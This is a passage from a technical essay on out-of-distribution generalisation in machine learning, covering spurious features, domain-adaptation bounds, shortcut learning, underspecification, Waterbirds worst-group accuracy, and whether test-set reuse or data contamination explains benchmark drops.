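The formulas in the preprint and the published paper differ from this. Their right-hand sides subtract the losses in the wrong order, and the OOD line uses coefficients refitted to OOD data. The theorem cannot require refitting, because adding a feature never raises a model's error when its coefficients are refitted. The proof starts from coefficients fitted in distribution, because only those are available in practice.

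The proof splits the OOD loss into two parts. One is the loss that the best possible OOD coefficients would leave, and the other is the excess from using ID coefficients instead. Adding a feature lowers the best possible loss but can raise the excess. In the worked example, a model with only the dose has an OOD error of 1.00 and no excess, because the best coefficient for the dose is the same in both environments. With the blood test, the best possible error falls to 0.90, but the excess rises to 1.60, for a total of 2.50. For general $s$, the excess is

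$$\frac{(s-1)^2}{4(1+s)}$$

Teney and colleagues' proof contains a term of the same form, whose numerator is the squared difference between $(\alpha^{\text{ID}})^2$ and $(\alpha^{\text{OOD}})^2$. The theorem applies when this difference is large enough for the excess to outweigh any gain from the extra feature.

The condition depends on the size of the difference, not its sign, but in the two-feature example only an increase in noise can satisfy it. If the blood test became perfectly precise, the ERM solution's error would fall to 0.25. More generally, if the noise variance in training is $s_0$ instead of 1, ERM gives the test a weight of $1/(1+s_0)$, and the test does harm once $s$ exceeds $1 + 2s_0$. A test with a variance of 0.1 in training gets a weight of 0.91 and becomes harmful when its variance exceeds 1.2, while one with a variance of 9 gets a weight of 0.1 and becomes harmful only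 above 19. So the less noisy a feature is in training, the more weight ERM gives it and the smaller the increase in variance needed to make it harmful.

The theorem proves that a loss can occur in a very simple model, but not that it is common. It also compares only models with and without a given feature, each with its best ID coefficients. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks behave like this, and Teney and colleagues report some on six datasets to support their claim that some networks do.

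### When nothing forces a trade-off

In-distribution and OOD accuracy need not trade off if the invariant features determine $y$ completely, as when debt alone decides who repays a loan. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that $\epsilon_{\text{inv}}$ has positive variance. The loss in OOD accuracy is also small when the invariant features explain nearly all the variation in $y$. If $e$ has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, ERM gives the blood test a weight of about 0.01. With $s = 9$, ERM's OOD error is then 0.0107, compared with 0.0100 for a predictor that ignores the test.

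There is also no trade-off if one of the available models has the lowest error on both distributions. No single weight achieves this in the example, but a model that also takes the patient's hospital as an input could use $w = 0.5$ where the test is precise and $w = 0.1$ where it isn't. Its errors would be 0.50 and 0.90, the lowest that any weighting of the two features can reach on each distribution.

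Even without knowing the hospital, a model can do better than the table suggests. The difference $x_{\text{spu}} - x_{\text{inv}}$ equals $e + n$. If the variables are normal, it falls outside the range from −4 to 4 for about 0.5% of patients in distribution and 21% out of distribution. A rule that uses $w = 0.5$ inside that range and $w = 0.1$ outside it has an ID error of 0.51 and an OOD error of 1.44. A fixed weight of 0.4 has higher errors of 0.52 and 1.80. So part of the apparent trade-off came from considering only linear models. The rest is unavoidable for a model that sees only the two features, because every pair of values can occur in both distributions and the best prediction for that pair differs between them.

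Teney and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own experiments. On the tissue image dataset they studied most closely, methods that used additional knowledge about the task beat both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy among their models. The trade-off they found on this dataset exists within one family of models trained in one way.

### The Ben-David bound

The worked example requires a full description of both distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask how much can be guaranteed with less. They consider tasks with two labels and a family $H$ of classifiers with VC dimension $h$, and they assume that somebody has $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $f$ in the family satisfies

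$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2h\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

Apart from the ID error $R_P(f)$, the terms on the right are the same for every classifier in the family.

The divergence $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how differently the inputs are distributed, but counts only differences that affect how often classifiers in $H$ disagree with each other. Half the divergence is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, between how often a pair disagrees on inputs from $P$ and how often it disagrees on inputs from $Q$. If one detector recognises cows by the animal and another by the pasture, they might disagree on 2% of the training photographs and 60% of photographs from a beach. Half the divergence would then be at least 58 percentage points. A small change in colour that makes no two classifiers disagree more often would add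 nothing, although it would count fully in a general measure of distance between distributions.

The hat indicates an estimate from the unlabelled samples. A researcher can compute one by marking the inputs from $P$ with 0 and those from $Q$ with 1, then training a classifier to tell them apart. The better the classifier separates them, the larger the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the best classifier is usually computationally intractable, so in practice the result is an approximation.

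The square-root term allows for error in this estimate. For straight lines in the plane and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.32 with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 0.04 with a million.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest value of $R_P(f) + R_Q(f)$ for any single classifier in $H$. If $\lambda$ is 2%, some classifier $f^*$ in $H$ has an error of at most 2% on each distribution. Anyone who could find $f^*$ would give up at most two percentage points of accuracy on either distribution, so when $\lambda$ is small, high accuracy on one doesn't require a large loss on the other. If $\lambda$ is large, Ben-David and colleagues conclude that there is no hope of finding a good OOD classifier by training on ID data alone.

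The terms add up because the proof bounds the error of $f$ on $Q$ in steps. This error is at most the error of $f^*$ on $Q$ plus the rate at which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on $Q$. That rate differs from their disagreement rate on $P$ by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on $P$ is at most the sum of their error rates on $P$. The errors of $f^*$ on $P$ and $Q$ sum to $\lambda$.

A lower ID error always gives a smaller upper bound on OOD error, but the OOD error itself can still rise. Suppose the three shared terms add up to 13 points. One classifier has 5% ID error and 8% OOD error, and another has 3% and 14%. Their bounds are 18% and 16%, so both satisfy the inequality, but the second classifier has the higher OOD error despite its smaller bound.

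However, the bound does limit how much ID and OOD accuracy can differ. The divergence and $\lambda$ are symmetric in the two distributions, so the ID error also cannot exceed the OOD error by more than their contribution, $C = \tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda$, leaving out the sampling term. If one classifier's ID error is more than $2C$ below another's, its OOD error must be lower too. When $C$ is 5 points, a classifier with an ID advantage of more than 10 points must also have the lower OOD error, but a smaller advantage could be reversed. This would fit a pattern in which large ID improvements improve OOD accuracy too, and trade-offs appear only among models of similar ID accuracy.

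How useful this is depends on $\lambda$, which nobody can estimate without labels from $Q$. In Cho's example with reversed labels, the inputs have the same distribution before and after the shift, so the divergence is zero and unlabelled data can't reveal the shift. But every classifier's errors on the two distributions add up to 100%, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound allows any OOD error.

Label noise also inflates $\lambda$, even when the distributions don't conflict. If $P$ and $Q$ are identical and the best classifier has 10% error, $\lambda$ is 20%, and the bound allows an OOD error 20 points above the ID error even though the two must be equal. In the classification version of the worked example, $\lambda$ is about 44%. The ERM solution's ID error is 17%, so the bound exceeds 60% before the divergence is added, while the actual OOD error is 31%. Most of this $\lambda$ reflects the difficulty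 of the task, because the lowest possible errors on the two distributions, 17% and 23%, add up to 40%.

### Broader training distributions

The bound that multiplies the ID error by the largest density ratio suggests a way to limit the loss, which is to train on a broader distribution. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* applies it to in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from its input alone, with no change to its parameters. Let $\pi$ be the density of tasks $\theta$ in training, $\rho$ their density when people use the model, and $L(\theta)$ the model's average loss on task $\theta$. Then

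$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[L(\theta)] \le \left(\sup_\theta \frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}\right)\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}[L(\theta)]$$

If the new tasks all lie close to one task $\theta^*$, the factor in front is proportional to $1/\pi(\theta^*)$. The guarantee is therefore weak for tasks that are rare in training and absent for tasks that never occur in training.

The ratio is not symmetric. In the regression example with normal noise, a model trained with $s = 1$ has no guarantee for $s = 9$, because the ratio grows without bound as measurement errors get larger. For a model trained with $s = 9$ and tested with $s = 1$, the ratio is never more than 3. ERM on the noisier data gives $w = 0.1$, with an error of 0.90 on those data and 0.82 on the precise data. ERM on the precise data gives an error of 0.50 on those data but 2.50 on the noisier data. A broader training distribution therefore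 protects against the shift but somewhat reduces performance on the narrower distribution.

The in-context learning paper studies the same choice for distributions over tasks. A distribution has heavy tails if values far from its centre are comparatively common. The normal distribution has light tails, while Student's t-distribution has tails that get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease. With three degrees of freedom and a variance of 1, the t-distribution's density four standard deviations from the mean is about 16 times that of the normal distribution. For tasks in that region, the factor in the bound is about one-sixteenth as large as it is under the normal distribution.

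A related theorem in the paper covers how quickly an ideal predictor identifies an unfamiliar task. After $T$ examples, the average discrepancy between the tasks it considers plausible and the true one is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}$$

apart from a term that does not depend on the choice of $\pi$ to leading order. For a task ten standard deviations from the mean, the logarithm is about 51 under the normal distribution and 10 under the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. By this measure, the light-tailed model may need about five times as many examples.

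Heavy tails have a cost because training sees only a finite number of tasks, $N$. The paper bounds the gap between the training loss and the loss on new tasks from the same distribution. When $\delta$, the permitted probability of failure, is very small, this bound contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{\delta^{1/q}\sqrt{N}}$$

where $q$ is the highest whole-number power of the task's size that has a finite average. Heavier tails mean a smaller $q$. For $\delta = 0.0001$, the first part, $\delta^{-1/q}$, is 100 with three degrees of freedom and about 2.8 with ten. These are upper limits on the gap, so they suggest a disadvantage of heavy tails but do not prove that one occurs in every case.

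To test the predictions, the paper trains small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on linear regression tasks with eight coefficients. It compares training tasks drawn from normal and heavier-tailed t-distributions of equal variance, then moves the centre of the test tasks away from zero. With unlimited training tasks, the normal distribution gives the lowest error for small shifts, while the t-distributions do better for large ones. With few training tasks, the t-distributions lose their advantage even under large shifts.

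The comparison at zero shift slightly favours the light-tailed model, because all the test tasks come from the normal distribution it trained on, whereas the other models already face a mild shift. The trade-off is also weaker in another experiment, where the transformers predict the next step of a random process that keeps returning to its mean. Heavy-tailed training distributions remain competitive on unshifted tasks in that experiment and still help under large shifts. The paper does not test language models trained on text, where the tasks have no simple coordinates and researchers cannot set the shape of their distribution so directly.

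## Why does training pick up spurious features?

In the poisoning example, the blood test helped ERM reduce training error because the dose alone did not determine the severity. But models often use spurious features even when the other features are sufficient. A detector can recognise a clearly visible bird in a photograph without the branch underneath, yet networks trained on such photographs often rely on the background. Most current explanations go back to three papers from 2020, on shortcut learning, simplicity bias and underspecification.

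### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ID test data but fails on OOD tests. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned to use position. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the class.

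All three rules would pass a test on held-out data from $P$, and nothing in the data indicates that shape is the right one. People expect a classifier of stars and moons to use shape, but if the task were to sort pictures by layout, shape would be the shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. This case is closer to the blood test, because that rate is useful information whenever the lungs are hard to read. The star and moon network didn't need any extra information, since shape alone was enough to determine every label.

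"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" attributes the star and moon network's reliance on position to inductive bias, which is everything that makes a learning system favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Inductive bias depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. The star and moon network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel, so it could easily use position. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, also does little to make a network keep learning once a simple predictor works.

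Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution. This explains little unless we can tell which solution is easiest without looking at what the network learned.

### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call one feature simpler than another if a classifier needs fewer straight pieces in its decision boundary to make the best use of it. For their simplest feature, one class has values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, so a single cut separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

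One experiment used a dataset with one simple feature and 49 complex (5-slab) features, any of which determines the label by itself. Shuffling a feature between examples destroys its link to the label, so it can show whether a trained network uses that feature. Performance fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled, but stayed perfect when all 49 others were. The result was the same for several types of network, and even with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks were capable of learning the complex features, because when the simple one was removed they did so from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy.

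An image version paired handwritten digits with photographs, every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and swapping the photographs had no effect on their predictions. When one of them, GoogLeNet, was trained on the photographs alone, it classified 95.4% of them correctly.

The digit was therefore both simpler and slightly more informative than the photograph, so this experiment can't show which property mattered. Shah and colleagues separated these properties in another experiment. They added noise to the simple feature so that no classifier could get more than 95% accuracy from it, and combined it with 7-slab features that each allowed 100%. Fully connected networks still used only the noisy feature and scored 94% to 95% on new data. A network that used the slabs would have been more accurate in distribution and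 unaffected by any change in the simple feature. In this case, relying on one feature lowered both ID and OOD accuracy, so there was no trade-off between them.

These networks labelled 98% to 100% of their *training* examples correctly, more than they could have using the noisy feature alone. They must have fitted many of the remaining examples in some way that didn't help on new data.

Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the simple feature on a simplified version of their data. They hypothesise that spurious features in real data tend to be the simple ones, but datasets of this kind cannot test that. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier experiments used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature, and provides one for networks with one hidden layer.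 Simplicity bias may also do harm without any obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that, even in balanced data, it can disadvantage groups whose examples are more complex for the model.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, which simplicity bias alone doesn't explain. They attribute the differences to underspecification. Many models can have about the same ID risk, and which one a training procedure returns can depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The seed typically sets the network's initial parameters and the order of the training examples.

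D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early on, when nearly everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the case counts determine only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ per day with $D = 10$ days and $\beta = 0.7$ per day with $D = 2$ days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The two models fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 5%. The forecast, they show, depends on the value of $D$ from which the fitting algorithm starts.

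D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate ID model must use spurious features. They cite Schölkopf's essay for the structural diagnosis, and the blood test is an example of it. A better OOD model has lower ID accuracy when there is a structural conflict, whereas with underspecification it may be among the models with equally good ID accuracy, but nothing in training selects it. They therefore suggest that steering training towards such a model need not reduce ID accuracy.

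An example from genetics shows how little ID accuracy can reveal about a model's choice of features. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that a model needs only one from each cluster, and which one it uses hardly affects ID accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues trained 1,000 models of eye pressure, which used different variants from these clusters, on mostly British participants. The models performed about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied much more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

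The best-known demonstration is slightly older and comes from natural language inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, used crude rules instead of grammar. They built a test called HANS, in which three such rules give the right answer for some pairs and the wrong one for others:

| Rule | What it assumes | A pair where it fails |
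|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies any sentence made from its words | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A sentence implies each complete grammatical part of itself | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

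McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, then trained the language model BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT, and only the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples varied. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI pairs. Guessing would score 50% on the HANS pairs where the lexical overlap rule fails, but the models scored between 5% and 55%. When the second sentence of these pairs swapped subject and object, as in the doctor and lawyer example, they scored between 0% and 66%.

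The models varied less on the other two rules. On examples where these rules give the wrong answer, no model scored above 14% for subsequences or 24% for constituents. Even on lexical overlap, the average was only 28%, well below chance. So random variation explains why some runs used more grammar than others, but only a shared bias, such as a preference for simple features, explains why nearly all of them leaned towards the crude rule.

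McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the training loss has many local minima that training could equally well reach. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research consistent with this, which grouped the 100 models by whether they lay in the same low-loss region of parameter space. These groups essentially matched the split between models that did relatively well on lexical overlap and models that failed.

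### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

HANS consists of specially written sentences that differ from the training data in several ways. To isolate a single spurious feature, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds, a dataset that researchers still use. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another collection. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds, and the background is the spurious feature. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against forest. Bird type and background define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

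Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, which makes it a measure of ID accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network by ERM until it classified every training image correctly. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Such failures barely affect the average. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training distribution, so raising accuracy on them from 60% to 100% would add only about half a percentage point.

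If only the proportions of the groups change, OOD accuracy can't fall below worst-group accuracy, because it is a weighted average of the group accuracies. This guarantee does not cover changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports notable drops in worst-group accuracy for most methods when the mix of species among the minority examples shifts.

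### A shared rule and memorised exceptions

A network can get every training image right, including all the waterbirds on land, and still fail on many new ones. The usual explanation is that it combines a general rule with memorised exceptions. Labelling by background alone is correct for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. Once the network has learned this rule, most of the remaining loss comes from the other 240. A large network has enough parameters to fit each of these using details peculiar to that image, such as the pattern of a few leaves. This brings training accuracy to 100%, but the details don't recur in new images, so the network still relies on the background there.

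Sagawa and colleagues' results suggest that the network learns the background rule first. After a single pass through the training data, the ERM network already had 93.8% average accuracy on new images, but its worst-group accuracy was about 7% on both training and new images. It was doing little more than classifying backgrounds. After 300 passes, worst-group accuracy was 100% on the training images and 60% on new ones. The gap between these figures is consistent with memorisation. However, memorising training images can't explain the rise from about 7% to 60% on new images, so the network must also have learned something general about birds.

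Kumar (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*. If the network fits each exception using its individual details, a small disturbance should change its prediction more easily for exceptions than for images that follow the rule. Kumar trained a network on Waterbirds, applied the same blur to every training image, and recorded whether the predicted label changed. It changed for about 70% of the exceptions, but for only 3.5% to 7.3% of the images where bird and background matched.

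Kumar then trained a new network using these results in place of group labels. He split the images of each bird type by whether their label had flipped, and sampled the resulting four sets equally often. For comparison, he trained another network the same way with the true groups.

| Group | Training images | Labels flipped by blur | Accuracy with ERM | Balanced by flips | Balanced by true groups |
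|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were used. The gain was large even though the detector was crude. Only 169 of the 462 images it flagged were exceptions, and it missed another 71. Sampling ordinary images too often apparently does little harm.

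Kumar reports that overall accuracy also rose, from 85.8% to 88.9% with the detected exceptions and 92.3% with the true groups. But these figures come from a test set in which each bird type appears equally often on land and water. If we weight the groups by their share of the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues do, average accuracy falls from 97.0% to 96.0% and 95.3%, respectively. So balancing the data raised accuracy on the worst group by more than 20 points and lowered in-distribution accuracy by one or two. Kumar trained each network only once, on one dataset, so the smaller of these differences could be due to chance.

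The flips are weaker evidence for memorisation than they may appear. Blur removes fine detail and leaves coarse shapes and colours, so it probably obscures the bird more than the background. A network that recognises a gull in a forest by its beak, without having memorised the image, could therefore change its label when blur erases the beak and leaves only the forest. When the background matches the bird, the label stays the same even without the beak. The method would therefore detect exceptions whether or not the network had memorised them. To test for memorisation, one could blur exceptions from outside the training set that the network classifies correctly. It can't have memorised those, so if their labels flipped just as often, the flips would not be a sign of memorisation.

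### What changes the preference?

As with the blood test, more data from the same distribution would leave the correlation in place. Ten times as many Waterbirds images might help somewhat, because about 2,400 exceptions are harder to memorise than 240, but a model could still classify 95% of the images correctly from the background alone. If the correlation is perfect, as with the stars and moons, no amount of data from that distribution will contain an exception. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcuts remain available even in datasets orders of magnitude larger. Changing the distribution is more effective. Pictures with stars in every corner would make position useless, and researchers have reduced networks' reliance on texture by altering the training images.

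The optimisation method also matters, including the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on artificial and partly artificial datasets where the invariant feature determines the label and a simpler, spurious feature agrees with it in all but 2.5% to 10% of training examples. Higher learning rates consistently made the networks more accurate on test data without the spurious correlation, up to the point where training became unstable. The same pattern held for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on a dataset of celebrity faces.

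They explain this by how confident the network is while it still follows the spurious feature. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it soon gets the exceptions confidently wrong, which cross-entropy penalises heavily. For a task with two labels, the loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin by which the network favours the correct label. Suppose 5% of examples are exceptions, and the network has a margin of 1 on ordinary examples and −1 on exceptions. The exceptions then account for 18% of the total loss. If the margins grow to 5 and −5, they account for 98%, and nearly all of the pressure on the parameters is to stop following the spurious feature. With a small learning rate, this pressure stays weaker, and the network can keep following the spurious feature while it memorises the exceptions. In the experiments, networks did better on data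 without the correlation if exceptions had at some point made up a larger share of their training loss.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues summarised earlier research as showing that large learning rates favour simple patterns shared across examples, while small ones favour complex patterns and memorisation. Barsbey and colleagues found that large learning rates discourage shortcuts, although the earlier research might seem to suggest the opposite. The two findings are compatible if a shortcut survives only when the network can memorise the exceptions to it. A network that can't easily memorise them has to find a pattern that covers them as well, such as the invariant feature.

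Higher learning rates also improved ID accuracy on standard image datasets, including ImageNet, and made the networks rely less on backgrounds. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that the ID gain comes partly from correctly classifying rare images that are exceptions to the spurious correlations in these datasets. If so, the same change in training improves accuracy both in and out of distribution.

A higher learning rate probably can't help if the training data contain no exceptions, because there are no confident errors to correct. It may also fail if the errors aren't confident. Shah and colleagues tried various learning rates on their noisy dataset, and the networks with the best validation accuracy still used only the simple feature. The examples that this feature misclassifies all lie close to the boundary between the classes, so a network that relies on it is never very confident about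 them.

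## Does reuse of a benchmark explain failure on new data?

A model that relies on spurious features can still have a high benchmark score that correctly measures its in-distribution accuracy. But a score can also overstate that accuracy if researchers have tuned their models on the same test examples for years, or if the examples have leaked into the training data. In either case, a drop on new data shows that the model never had the in-distribution accuracy its score suggested.

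### How reuse could inflate a score

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts two ways of using a test set. One experimenter designs all the models before testing any of them, while another sees the scores of earlier models before designing the next. Suppose a task has two labels, the test set has 10,000 examples, and each of 1,000 models guesses at random. The first experimenter's best model will score about 51.6% by luck, only 1.6 points above its true accuracy of 50%.

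The second experimenter can do much better by reversing the predictions of every model that scored below 50% and letting all 1,000 models vote on each example. With $k$ models and $N$ test examples, the vote's expected accuracy on the test set is about

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi N}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 60% for 1,000 models and 79% for 10,000, although the vote is still no better than a coin flip on fresh data. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites the same growth rate, $\sqrt{k/N}$, for a known attack of this kind.

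Researchers who keep whatever change raises the test score are using the test set as feedback. Later models have usually gone through more rounds of this tuning. If reuse explained much of their progress, the models with the highest scores would lose the most accuracy on a new test set, and some would fall behind older models.

### The rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets

Recht and colleagues looked for this pattern in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images in ten classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade. For CIFAR-10, the team took 2,000 new images from its larger source collection, Tiny Images, and matched the original mix of keywords within each class. Two team members did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. As in the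 original procedure, paid online workers selected the images that belonged to a given class from grids of 48 candidates.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, PNASNet fell from first place to third, but it scored within a tenth of a point of the new leader. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method lost 12.5, from 85.6% to 73.1%. So the models with the highest scores lost the least, which is the opposite of what heavy overfitting to the test set would produce.

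The top models' smaller drops in accuracy are weaker evidence than the stable ranking, because a model with 98.4% accuracy makes few errors to begin with. Its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's almost doubled. The ranking is the same whether we count errors or correct answers.

Recht and colleagues suspected that their images were slightly harder. To test this, they built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate images, varying only how they used the workers' selections. They also checked the images by hand and removed any with wrong labels.

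| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who selected each image | Change in average accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest selection rates in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks after AlexNet, an influential 2012 network. The team therefore attributed the drop mainly to a small distribution shift. They could not rule out that reuse contributed about the same number of points to every model's drop, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

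These figures were still puzzling, because workers selected the original images 71% of the time on average and the matched images 73%, so the matched set should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the problem to the small number of workers who saw each image, often about ten. Suppose that 90% of workers would select a clear image and 60% an unclear one, and that 90% of ImageNet's images are clear but only 40% of the Flickr candidates are. Among images that exactly eight of ten workers selected, 94% of those from ImageNet would be clear, compared with 52% of those from Flickr. Matching on the observed rate therefore lets too many unclear images into the new set.

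Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets of images to 40 new workers each. The average selection rate was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder. After correcting for this, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. Test-set reuse could account for some of the remainder, but so could other differences between the two sets.

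### Kaggle competitions

A cleaner test would use two test sets known to come from the same distribution. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, creates such pairs by randomly splitting the test examples into a public and a private part without revealing which is which. Contestants submit predictions for all the examples and see their public score immediately, but they see their private score only after the deadline. They can therefore tune their models to the public part but not to the private one, and the difference between the two scores estimates the effect of reuse.

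*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) drew attention to the dangers of reuse and cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues checked this claim on 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private accuracy nearly always rose together and stayed nearly equal. Overfitting should be worst among the top 10% of submissions, but in the four largest competitions, the public and private accuracy of these submissions differed by at most about one point, and not always in the direction that overfitting predicts.

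Five of the 34 competitions had larger average gaps, but one of them had not split its data randomly and the others had very small test sets. One of these had only 90 public examples, and another drew all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Their statistical tests found more small discrepancies than chance would produce, so they don't claim that reuse had no effect.

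The largest competition received 35,247 submissions and had 249,344 public test examples. On a two-label task with that many submissions and examples, the voting attack could raise the accuracy of random guesses to about 62%, so reusing the test set could in theory have inflated scores even in this competition.

One likely reason why test set reuse causes so little overfitting is that models trained on the same data make similar predictions. The attack needs independent guesses, and a thousand similar networks provide far fewer than a thousand of them. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) offers another reason. With two classes, learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer, but with ImageNet's thousand classes it rules out only one.

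Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of deliberately tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run, they trained 30 models with random settings, then chose one by its accuracy on separate validation data and another by its accuracy on the test set. On CIFAR-10, the two choices had the same test accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they were the same model. For most architectures, the average gain from choosing on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of architectures barely changed when the test set was used to choose models for all of them. A researcher who tunes on the test set still gains an unfair advantage over one who does not. The experiment also tried only 30 random settings at a time, so it doesn't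 measure the effect of a decade of deliberate redesign.

### GSM1k and leaked test items

Language models can also memorise test items directly. Many benchmarks are available online with their answers, and developers can include them by accident when they train a model on text from the internet.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the ImageNet replication's approach to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of arithmetic word problems. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched them to the original problems in number of steps and size of answers.

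They then checked whether the new problems were harder. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old. Two language models that predate GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets. The rebuilt ImageNet test set had no comparable check with models that could not have adapted to the original.

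The worst-affected models lost about 8 points on the new problems. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on them, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Even the models with large drops had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

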